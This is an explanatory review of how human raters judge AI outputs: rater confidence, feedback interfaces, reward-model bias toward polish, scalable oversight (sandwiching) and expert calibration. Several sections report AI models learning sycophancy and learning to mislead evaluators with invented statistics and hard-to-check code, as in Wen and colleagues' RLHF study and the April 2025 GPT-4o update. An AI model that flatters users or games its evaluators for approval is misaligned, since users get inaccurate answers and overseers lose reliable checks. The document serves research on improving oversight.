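Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, show that raters' confidence can rise without evidence that their accuracy has. Of the feelings raters report, confidence may be the one developers are most tempted to treat as a measure of accuracy. The study had 410 crowdworkers label remarks from recorded community conversations. In the main experiment, the remarks came from people in New York talking about the pandemic, and annotators chose from 20 labels such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five annotators labeled each of 200 remarks.

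Some annotators worked without help. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either in a line of text, with or without a note that the source was AI, or already highlighted on the form. In a final survey, annotators who saw suggestions in any of these forms were more confident in their answers than those who worked without help. They also felt they understood the task better and could better explain the community's concerns.

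| | No suggestions | GPT-4 suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per remark | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five annotators chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |

Annotators with suggestions took 12 to 25 seconds longer, although the researchers had expected the suggestions to save time. Part or all of the extra time may be due to an additional question these annotators had to answer for each remark, about how helpful and accurate the suggestions were.

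Seeing text suggestions moved annotators' labels strongly toward GPT-4's. For example, annotators without help labeled four remarks as coming from people who based their decision about vaccination on data, while annotators who saw the suggestions labeled 19 that way. Someone studying why New Yorkers got vaccinated could reach a different conclusion depending on which set of labels they used.

But the experiment doesn't show that the labels became less accurate. Choosing labels required interpretation, annotators often disagreed even without suggestions, and there was no independent set of correct answers. GPT-4's suggestions may have misled the annotators or pointed out things they had missed. Schroeder and colleagues did include two test questions per annotator, which people failed about equally often with and without suggestions. But the researchers had chosen questions on which nearly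 everyone agreed, so these could detect only gross misunderstanding.

The experiment does show that common signs of quality can improve when annotators simply copy the same source. Agreement among annotators rose, as it would have if they had become more accurate. GPT-4 also seemed to get better at the task. The researchers compared its labels with the annotators' majority labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing and extra labels. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the majority labels of unaided annotators and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions as text, although its own labels were the same both times.

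In *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged whether news articles leaned left, right or center, before and after seeing a GPT-4 model's label and explanation. Their confidence rose whether or not the model's label matched the reference label. The reference labels described the publisher's general leaning, so the model was not always wrong when its label differed. But two trained annotators agreed with 90% and 82% of the reference labels, which suggests that most were reasonable.

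The result is similar when answers are plainly right or wrong. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) reports that people answering questions about videos usually accepted what a deceptive AI told them. Their accuracy fell considerably, but they were about as confident as people without AI. In a small experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered a question alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy to 49.8%. The explanation made them more confident but not more accurate (48.8%).

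AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. In two studies in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI declined to commit to an answer 36% and 44% of the time, but almost never declined when they could ask an AI. In a further study, access to AI advice nearly doubled people's confidence, and paying them for accuracy did not make them significantly more willing to withhold an answer. Raters who would otherwise mark two answers as a tie or skip a question outside their knowledge might similarly submit a confident choice after seeing an AI's opinion. If so, the developer would lose a warning about which judgments to check.

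### An interface that was more accurate but slower

Raters mostly praised DxHF, the interface that splits answers into short claims, and it did make them more accurate. They were wrong mainly about speed. Some called it faster, although it was slower on average.

The gain of 4.7 points is statistically significant, but it rests on few examples and was measured against reference labels that can be wrong. Each of the 160 participants made five comparisons with each interface, or 800 per interface, so the difference amounts to about 38 judgments. All the comparisons used the same ten pairs of answers, and DxHF might do better or worse on another ten pairs, however many people judged them.

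Shi and colleagues collected confidence ratings but don't report average confidence for either interface, so readers can't tell whether DxHF made people surer as well as more accurate. They used the ratings only to exclude people who had given the highest rating, which left 138 participants and widened the accuracy gap between the interfaces from 4.7 to 6.4 points. They conclude that DxHF helps most when people are uncertain, as their computer simulations had also suggested.

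That may be true, but DxHF could have changed how certain people felt. Some participants said it made them more confident in their decisions. If so, excluding the most confident people could remove different kinds of judgments from the two sides of the comparison. Researchers could avoid this by first identifying which pairs leave raters unsure on an ordinary screen, then testing DxHF on those pairs.

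The evidence on satisfaction has a similar gap. The main trial collected comments but no ratings of usefulness. The smaller trial of three versions did collect such ratings, and they differed by more than chance would explain, but the researchers report no test of whether accuracy also differed. That trial also didn't include the ordinary side-by-side screen. So neither trial can show whether a satisfaction survey would have picked DxHF over the screen it was meant to replace.

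The comments include details that a single average would miss. Several people wanted DxHF for complicated questions and the ordinary screen for simple ones. One warned that a rater who reads only the separate claims may miss the overall impression of a text. A developer could test both ideas by comparing raters' accuracy with each screen on simple questions, complicated questions, and errors visible only in the full text.

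### When opinions and accuracy agreed

| Study | Where they agreed | Where they parted | What the design can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues (2020) | People valued explanations and did better with them | Most preferred the explanations that exposed fewer of the AI's mistakes | Whether the same would happen with other designs |
| Buçinca and colleagues (2021) | People liked AI help and did better with it on average | People liked working alone least but did best that way when the AI was wrong | How people would treat a real AI, or one that was wrong more or less often |
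| Schroeder and colleagues | Unknown | Unknown, though confidence rose | Whether the labels became more or less accurate |
| Shi and colleagues | Comments on DxHF were mostly favorable, and accuracy rose | Some raters called it faster, but it was slower | Whether raters were more satisfied or more confident with it than with the ordinary screen |

In both nutrition experiments, people judged correctly whether to have help but misjudged what to do when the help was wrong. One likely reason is that a single rating covers every item. An AI that is right on three meals out of four makes most of the work easier and most of the answers better, so people rate it well. They often don't notice its mistakes, which affect a minority of items.

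If that were the whole explanation, telling people which answers they got wrong should bring their opinions into line with their accuracy. *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this may not be enough. In the experiment, 98 people judged whether 40 claims were true. They first answered alone and could then ask for advice, which the researchers had written in one of eight styles. After each final answer, they immediately learned whether it was correct. At the end, they ranked the styles.

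Advice raised average accuracy from 56% to 72%, but the style people liked most raised it by an amount small enough to be chance. That style surrounded the relevant fact with distracting detail. A style that mixed facts with absurd statements, such as a baseball player competing at underwater ping-pong, raised accuracy by about 18 points, but people did not rank it highly. They said they wanted short, simple advice. Confidence rose with all eight styles, including one that only asked probing questions and did not improve accuracy.

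Eight styles allow a better test of whether people prefer what works than two or three interfaces do. However, Sabouri and colleagues paired each style with its own five claims, so a style may have seemed to help more or less because of its claims. Testing every style with every claim would separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the claims. They also contradict themselves about which style helped most, naming advice that reasons step by step in one place and advice that simply states the key fact in another.

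## What happens when a model is trained on errors raters do not notice

If raters accept an AI's mistakes and a developer trains a model on thousands of those judgments, the model can make the same kinds of mistakes in answers that no rater ever sees. The harm depends on how often raters are wrong and whether they tend to be wrong about the same things.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose nine raters each judge which of two answers is correct, each is right 70% of the time, and the developer goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, one rater's mistake doesn't make another rater's mistake on the same item any more likely. The majority is right whenever at least five of the nine are, and the probability of that is

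Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(9 − *k*), summed from *k* = 5 to 9,

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* raters out of nine. The sum is about 0.90, so the majority is right on 90% of items. But if all nine raters err on the same 30% of items, the majority is still wrong on 30%. Mistakes that raters tend to share are systematic errors, and collecting more ratings does not remove them.

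Real groups of raters probably fall in between. The middle column below shows the case where all raters are wrong on the same 15% of items and their other errors are independent.

| Raters per item | Independent errors | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 9 | 90% | 84% | 70% |
| 25 | 98% | 85% | 70% |

A developer can't distinguish these cases with a satisfaction survey. In all three, raters use the same screen, are right equally often and get no sign of their mistakes, so there is no reason for their survey answers to differ. Checking whether raters agree could even mislead the developer, because two raters with independent errors agree on only 58% of items (0.7² + 0.3²), while two who make identical errors always agree. To find the shared errors, the developer needs reference answers that don't contain them.

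### How a reward model learns to value polish

The formula that turns a difference in scores into the chance that a rater prefers one answer is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It says nothing about why an answer has a high score. To see what follows from this, suppose that raters respond to two features of an answer, correctness and polish. Let *c* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and let *s* be 1 for a polished answer and 0 for a plain one. The difference in scores between answers A and B is then

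*d* = *a*(*c*_A − *c*_B) + *b*(*s*_A − *s*_B),

where *a* is how much correctness counts with raters and *b* is how much polish does. If raters ignored polish, *b* would be zero. But smooth prose can make an answer seem more likely to be true, so *b* is probably positive for many raters.

Liu and colleagues point out that when scores are a weighted sum of features like this, fitting the reward model amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. With enough varied comparisons, the regression recovers the weights raters actually used, including *b*. The fit is statistically successful because the reward model now predicts raters' choices as well as possible.

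Take *a* = 1 and *b* = 1.5:

| Pair of answers, one correct | *d* in favor of the correct one | Raters who pick it |
|---|---|---|
| Equally polished | 1 | 73% |
| Only the correct one is polished | 2.5 | 92% |
| Only the incorrect one is polished | −0.5 | 38% |

In the last row, most raters pick the wrong answer, and the reward model learns to score it half a point higher. More ratings would only make that half-point estimate more precise. Random errors have a milder effect. If raters ignored polish but chose blindly one time in five, they would pick the correct answer 68% of the time instead of 73%. The correct answer's lead would shrink from 1 point to about 0.8, but the reward model would still rank it first.

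The developer then trains the language model toward high scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes an idealized version of this step, in which training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(β*r*) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's score, and β is how hard the developer pushes toward high scores.

The effect on accuracy depends on which answers the model tends to write. Suppose it starts out right 60% of the time. In the first column below, all its correct answers are plain and all its incorrect ones are polished, as might happen when the honest answer is hedged. In the second column, correct and incorrect answers are equally likely to be polished.

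| β | Accuracy if only incorrect answers are polished | Accuracy if polish is unrelated to correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 48% | 80% |
| 2 | 36% | 92% |
| 4 | 17% | 99% |

The results in both columns come from the same reward model. Raters' preference for polished answers doesn't reduce accuracy when polish and correctness are unrelated, but it reduces accuracy a great deal on questions where the wrong answers are the polished ones.

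Shapira and colleagues prove that light training makes a behavior more common when answers showing it score higher on average than answers that don't. With heavier training, a few extremely high-scoring answers can reverse the effect.

They applied the rule to sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter users too much. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Generating more replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest.

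Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the invented example, the equivalent penalty is half a point off polished wrong answers, which would keep accuracy at 60%. But applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect the fault during training, and they did not test it.

### An experiment on training for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the whole process with real evaluators. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training on a reward model. They used two small models of the time. One answered two-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs.

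For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. A task-specific one was trained on people's earlier judgments of similar arguments, and a general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare replies from two AI models. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way, with an average of 2.4 simple tests each.

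Thirty-five experienced readers and ten student programmers then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes per question, with the passage on screen, and the programmers had ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong judgments, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
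|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its outputs, although the outputs were hardly more correct. With the task-specific reward, their judgments were less accurate than a coin toss. On the questions, they marked more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence than before training. On the programs, they also marked more wrong answers as correct, mostly with 75% confidence. These confidence ratings are not true probabilities, because the pay scheme discouraged people from saying they were unsure.

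Evaluators kept trying, but the outputs became harder to check after training. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and their average time on programs rose slightly, from 540 to 558 seconds. The question-answering model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One program passed all four tests an evaluator wrote, and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests.

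In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead. Correctness improved, and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the approval-like rewards. This suggests that those rewards caused the problem, rather than training itself.

### Objections to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found two serious problems with the question-answering task. During training, the software cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, and by their estimate 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models also scored arguments about each story without receiving any of its text.

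Under these conditions, the model had little chance of learning to give correct answers, and the reward model could not reliably distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. A reward model that can't observe *c* in the formula above can learn only from features like polish.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and got a similar result, in which rewards rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but again cut the stories short and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement seems to have come from access to the full story.

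The original researchers replied that the limits were part of the design, since real evaluators also work with limited information. That fairly describes some rating jobs, but the paper did not mention these limits and presented its training as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain with the task-specific reward or on the programming task, where the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

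The experiment is still good evidence that people can become worse at judging a model's outputs after the model is trained on something like their approval, but it is poor evidence of how large the effect is in a well-run training process. The criticism also matters for designing feedback interfaces, because a rater who can't see the source document is in much the same position as the reward model that was never given the story.

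### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has led to misleading behavior in real products. Unlike hired raters, users judge replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this increases sycophancy, since someone who has just stated a mistaken belief is likely to prefer a reply that agrees with it.

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward,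 which had limited sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's results on its standard tests generally looked good, and the small share of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favorable results, and it released the update because users had responded well.

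By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first public statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

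The testers' unease was a better guide than users' approval. This is consistent with the evidence against relying on how raters feel, because the testers were describing the model's behavior, which they knew well, rather than their own comfort. It is a single case, and OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. The company called its explanation of the cause an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs-up reward from those of the other changes.

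### Whether people rate flattering answers higher

Later experiments tested directly whether people prefer flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 2,405 participants in total. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI.

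People who got the sycophantic replies felt more in the right, by 25% to 62% depending on the experiment, and were less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and rated its replies as better. A preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reports quality ratings about 9% higher for the sycophantic replies in each of the two experiments it covers. A warm, humanlike tone made no significant difference to how right people felt, so the content of the replies seems to have mattered more than their style. The third experiment can't show that people's judgments became less accurate, because the real conflicts had no independent verdict on who was right.

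In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one AI model that differed only in their instructions. They measured accuracy by having a simulated user repeatedly challenge the model's answers to factual questions. Separately, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day workweek with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales.

| Version | Accuracy after challenges | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
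|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The most accurate version got the lowest ratings. Ratings for the other three did not differ significantly, although accuracy fell from about 60% to 9%. A developer could not have used the ratings to tell a moderately reliable assistant from one that gave up nearly every correct answer. But the participants were discussing matters of opinion and never saw the factual errors, so they did not knowingly prefer a less accurate assistant. The instructions may have changed the model's tone as well as its readiness to agree, and Naveed and Fain cannot tell which change participants disliked.

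In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had about 1,000 people read AI replies to descriptions of conflicts. The replies ranged from critical to gushing. Participants trusted neutral or mildly supportive replies more than critical ones and rated them as more competent, but both ratings fell when the flattery became obvious. They read several replies and rated each on statements such as "This AI assistant is just telling me what I wanted to hear", which may have made them more alert to flattery than ordinary users are. If people mark down the flattery they recognize, training on their ratings should discourage gushing replies but could still reward agreement mild enough to pass for good advice.

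## What to compare raters' judgments with

A developer needs reference answers to measure raters' accuracy. These can come from facts and tests, errors the developer has planted, experts who know more than the raters, or later events. Questions of value need a different approach because no fact settles them.

### Facts, tests and planted errors

The most dependable reference answers are ones that anybody can verify. Anyone can look up when two countries signed a treaty, or run a program to see whether it returns the right output. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and answer keys contain mistakes. Questions that are easy to check may also differ from the ones a company needs people to judge. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that experts do no better than other people on almanac questions such as the population of Venice, and that their scores on such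 questions don't predict how well they answer questions in their own field. Similarly, an interface that helps raters with trivia may not help them much in judging legal advice.

A developer can also take an output that specialists have checked and plant a mistake in it, such as a wrong drug dose or an invented citation. The developer then knows which mistake a careful rater should catch. Some outputs have to stay unaltered, because otherwise a rater who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

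Planted errors may not resemble the errors a model makes itself. A wrong dose planted in an otherwise correct answer may clash with the sentences around it, whereas a model that is mistaken about the dose may write a whole answer that fits the mistake. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar problem in experiments where researchers assign an AI an answer to defend, and the answer is wrong half the time. The even split lets researchers measure performance on right and wrong cases equally well. But a model may not defend an assigned error the way it would defend its own, and raters have less reason to defer to an AI that is wrong half the time than to one they know is usually right. A developer could instead use mistakes the model has actually made, but only those that somebody has noticed.

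### Experts and later outcomes

For many outputs, the best available reference is the judgment of someone with more knowledge, time or information than the raters. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) recommends handpicking experts, training them on the rating criteria and common biases, and then having them provide baseline labels. A second AI model is not a substitute for an expert because, as *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) points out, two models may agree that an answer is "balanced" when a specialist would not.

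More time can be enough to get good reference answers, even from people without more knowledge. In one experiment, people had five minutes to answer a multiple-choice question about a story of some 5,000 words, and got 49% right. Teams of readers without a time limit had scored about 94% on such questions. A developer could therefore give ordinary readers half an hour with the original story, rather than an AI summary of it.

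Outcomes that become known later are useful for comparison because nobody can look them up in advance. For a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, researchers asked nine experts to estimate the size of the fish catch and similar quantities in 2006, then checked the estimates against government reports published afterwards. But according to Colson and Cooke, researchers had later observed the quantities they most wanted to know in only two of 45 older studies of expert judgment, and in none of 33 newer ones. Outcomes also depend on luck. If a doctor correctly puts the risk of a complication at 10%, it will still happen to about one patient in ten, so it takes many outcomes to tell a good judge from a bad one.

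### Sandwiching

In a sandwiching experiment, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, non-experts work with an AI model and experts then score the results. The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of the two groups (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*). The non-experts may use the model however they like but get no help from the experts, not even through existing written material. If they do nearly as well as experts would, their way of using the model has made up for much of what they don't know. The long-term aim is to find methods that also help with questions no expert can answer, and a method that succeeds in this test might do so.

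Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, with published answers in place of the experts. Participants answered 100 exam questions or 100 questions about stories, with and without an AI chatbot:

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals without AI | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| Individuals with AI | 75% | 77% |
| Group vote without AI | 66% | 50% |
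| Group vote with AI | 78% | 86% |
| Experts or untimed readers (estimates) | 90% | 94% |

One way to summarize such results is to calculate how much of the gap between non-experts and experts the AI closed:

share of gap closed = (assisted − unassisted) / (expert − unassisted).

For the group votes, this gives 50% on the exam questions and 83% on the story questions. Participants' average confidence also rose from 54% to 80% on the exam questions and from 38% to 75% on the stories. But group votes with the maximum confidence the scoring allowed (99%) were right only 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories.

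These figures come from just four people per task. The researchers left out a fifth person in each group who had outperformed the AI without help, because the design requires people who need help. They also revealed the right answer after each question, which real raters seldom learn.

Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that people did worse on exam questions when they exchanged more than one message with the AI. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But the researchers suspect that people often answered by themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the AI's. People who do this can score higher than either they or the AI would alone, without ever noticing any of the AI's mistakes.

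Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments, and neither method they tested gave an overall advantage. In the first, 192 people answered questions that were hard for non-specialists, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Reading arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, but not overall. In the second, people became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. A sandwiching experiment should therefore check whether people do better than they would by accepting every answer the AI gives.

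Sandwiching can also test whether people get what they want from a model. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people who know little about software development guide a model as it writes a plan for a program, and the researchers evaluate how well each plan reflects what the person had in mind.

### Cooke's classical model

Sandwiching relies on the experts being right, and they may not be. Since the late 1980s, risk analysts have used the classical model, developed by Roger Cooke and colleagues, to test experts before relying on them. Along with the questions the analysts want answered, the experts answer seed questions from their own field. The experts don't know the answers to the seed questions, but the analysts do or soon will.

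For each question, an expert gives three numbers. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. The numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the truth with probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Let *s*ₖ be the share of the *N* seed questions for which the truth was in interval *k*. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formulas. To get the calibration score, the analyst first computes

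*T* = 2*N* Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ/*p*ₖ),

which is zero when the shares match the stated probabilities exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom would be at least as large as *T*. It is a p-value, so it tells analysts roughly how often an expert whose probabilities were right would do this badly by chance. A score near 1 is good, and a score below 0.05 would lead a statistician to doubt the expert's probabilities.

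An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful. The information score therefore rewards narrow ranges. If *r*ₖ is the fraction of the whole plausible range that interval *k* takes up, then

information = the average over questions of Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*r*ₖ).

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. Analysts choose the cutoff that makes the weighted combination of experts score best on the seed questions.

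In a hypothetical example, two experts answer the same ten questions, whose answers could plausibly range from 0 to 100. The cautious expert answers 20, 50 and 80 to every question, and the bold one answers 45, 50 and 55.

| | Cautious expert | Bold expert |
|---|---|---|
| True values in each interval | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.76 |
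| Weight, without a cutoff | 98% | 2% |

The bold expert's information score is nearly eight times as high, but the cautious expert's calibration score is more than 400 times as high. Calibration usually dominates the weights in real studies too, so experts can't make up for poor calibration by sounding precise.

Many experts do badly on this test. In 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, Colson and Cooke found that 233 of 320 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. In the Great Lakes study, the method gave all the weight to two of the nine experts. The weighted combination of their judgments had a calibration score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 when all nine experts had equal weight.

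### Whether the weights improve the answers

That comparison gives the weighted combination an advantage, because the researchers tested it on the same 13 questions they had used to set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes early evidence for the method for the same reason, and adds that the comparisons used the method's own scores. Cross-validation solves the first problem by setting the weights on some seed questions and testing them on the rest.

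Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used 80% of the questions to set the weights. On the remaining questions, the weighted combination had a higher combined score than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, extended this to 49 studies, and the weighted combination did better in 42. Its average calibration score was lower than that of equal weights (0.43 against 0.54), but it did better overall because its ranges were narrower. Someone who mainly wants calibrated ranges might therefore prefer equal weights.

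There is also some evidence that weighting brings the best guess closer to the truth. Eggstaff and colleagues analyzed older studies and found that the weighted combination's middle estimate was closer to the true value than the equally weighted one's in 74% of 75 million tests. There were so many tests because the analysis reused the same questions in every possible split.

Other researchers found less benefit from weighting. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found that weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke object that this procedure is biased against weighting, because leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who answered it badly. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argue that unequal weights are unlikely to help much, because expertise is hard to measure reliably. In a reply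 with the same title, Cooke (2015) points to public data on experts' performance that Bolger and Rowe had not used.

Experts' scores seem to reflect real differences. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, which would change little if the experts differed only by luck. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than those of 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce only two or three such studies. But the exact weights can be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 16 seed questions, eight of the 20 experts received weight in at least one split of the questions, and for seven of those eight the weight ranged from 0 to 100%.

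Seed questions can also be too similar. If they all concern the same region in the same year, one surprising event can make a good expert wrong about many of them at once. In Calleo's simulations, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts failed a test that only 5% should fail. In three real studies, 18 to 21 related questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Similarly, ten questions about a single news article would provide less information about a rater than ten questions about different articles.

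A developer choosing experts to label AI outputs doesn't need all of this, since most labels are choices rather than ranges of numbers. The developer can still test candidates on varied examples from their field with known answers, and rely on those who do well.

### Correcting for imperfect labels

Even good experts make mistakes, so an interface's measured accuracy is usually only its agreement with imperfect labels. Suppose each item has two options, raters choose the correct one with probability *a*, and labels are correct with probability *q*. A rater agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, then

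observed agreement = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*).

Solving for *a* gives

*a* = (observed agreement − (1 − *q*)) / (2*q* − 1).

With *q* = 0.8, even a perfect rater would agree with only 80% of the labels. For the DxHF trial by Shi and colleagues, the corrected figures depend on how good the labels were (the first row is the original result):

| Share of labels that are correct | Ordinary screen | DxHF | Difference |
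|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 61.6% | 66.3% | 4.7 points |
| 90% | 64.5% | 70.4% | 5.9 points |
| 80% | 69.3% | 77.2% | 7.8 points |
| 70% | 79.0% | 90.8% | 11.8 points |

Random errors in the labels therefore make both the accuracy and the difference look smaller than they are. Correcting for these errors magnifies the uncertainty by the same factor as the difference, so it doesn't strengthen the evidence that one interface is better. It also requires a good estimate of *q*, which a developer could get by having specialists carefully recheck a random sample of labels.

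The correction fails when raters and labels tend to be wrong about the same items. In the invented trial, raters were right 78% of the time with Plain and 70% with Summary. Suppose the developer doesn't know these rates and has only labels from an earlier group of raters. The labels are right for 80% of the pairs and wrong for the other 20%, where the incorrect answer is more polished. Summary makes raters more likely to choose the polished, incorrect answer in those pairs, as the labels do.

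| | Plain | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 78% | 70% |
| Accuracy where the label is right | 78% | 80% |
| Accuracy where the label is wrong | 78% | 30% |
| Agreement with the labels | 67% | 78% |
| "Corrected" accuracy | 78% | 97% |

The developer would conclude that Summary is much better when it is actually worse. The correction makes this mistake larger because it assumes that raters agree with wrong labels only by accident.

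This is a concern for the DxHF trial, because its labels were crowdworkers' earlier choices of the more helpful answer. Shi and colleagues reduced one likely shared bias by excluding pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 30 words, but the crowdworkers and the trial's raters may have shared other biases. If 80% of the labels for the trial's ten pairs were correct, two were wrong, and the result could depend heavily on which two. The figures of 69% and 77% therefore illustrate the formula but are not reliable estimates of accuracy. The bias can be worse when labelers have seen an AI's suggestions, as in the study by Schroeder and colleagues.

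### Questions of value

Some questions, such as whether a joke is too cruel, have no correct answer to compare a judgment with. Many of these questions have a factual part, which a developer can test separately. For example, whether a reply about fasting is harmful depends partly on what the fast would do to the body. For the rest, the developer can at least ask whether a rating reflects the rater's real view.

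*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that many ratings don't reflect genuine preferences. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In the PRISM dataset, one rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a greeting and an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which raters score how harmful a request is from 0 to 100, one rater scored two versions of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

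Less extreme cases were common. When PRISM raters scored nearly identical exchanges, their scores differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of pairs. The researchers examined 44 cases in which identical exchanges received scores this far apart. They judged that 25 showed no real preference, 14 showed a preference formed on the spot, four came from confusion about the task, and one reflected a real but unsettled view. These counts depend on how the researchers interpreted each case.

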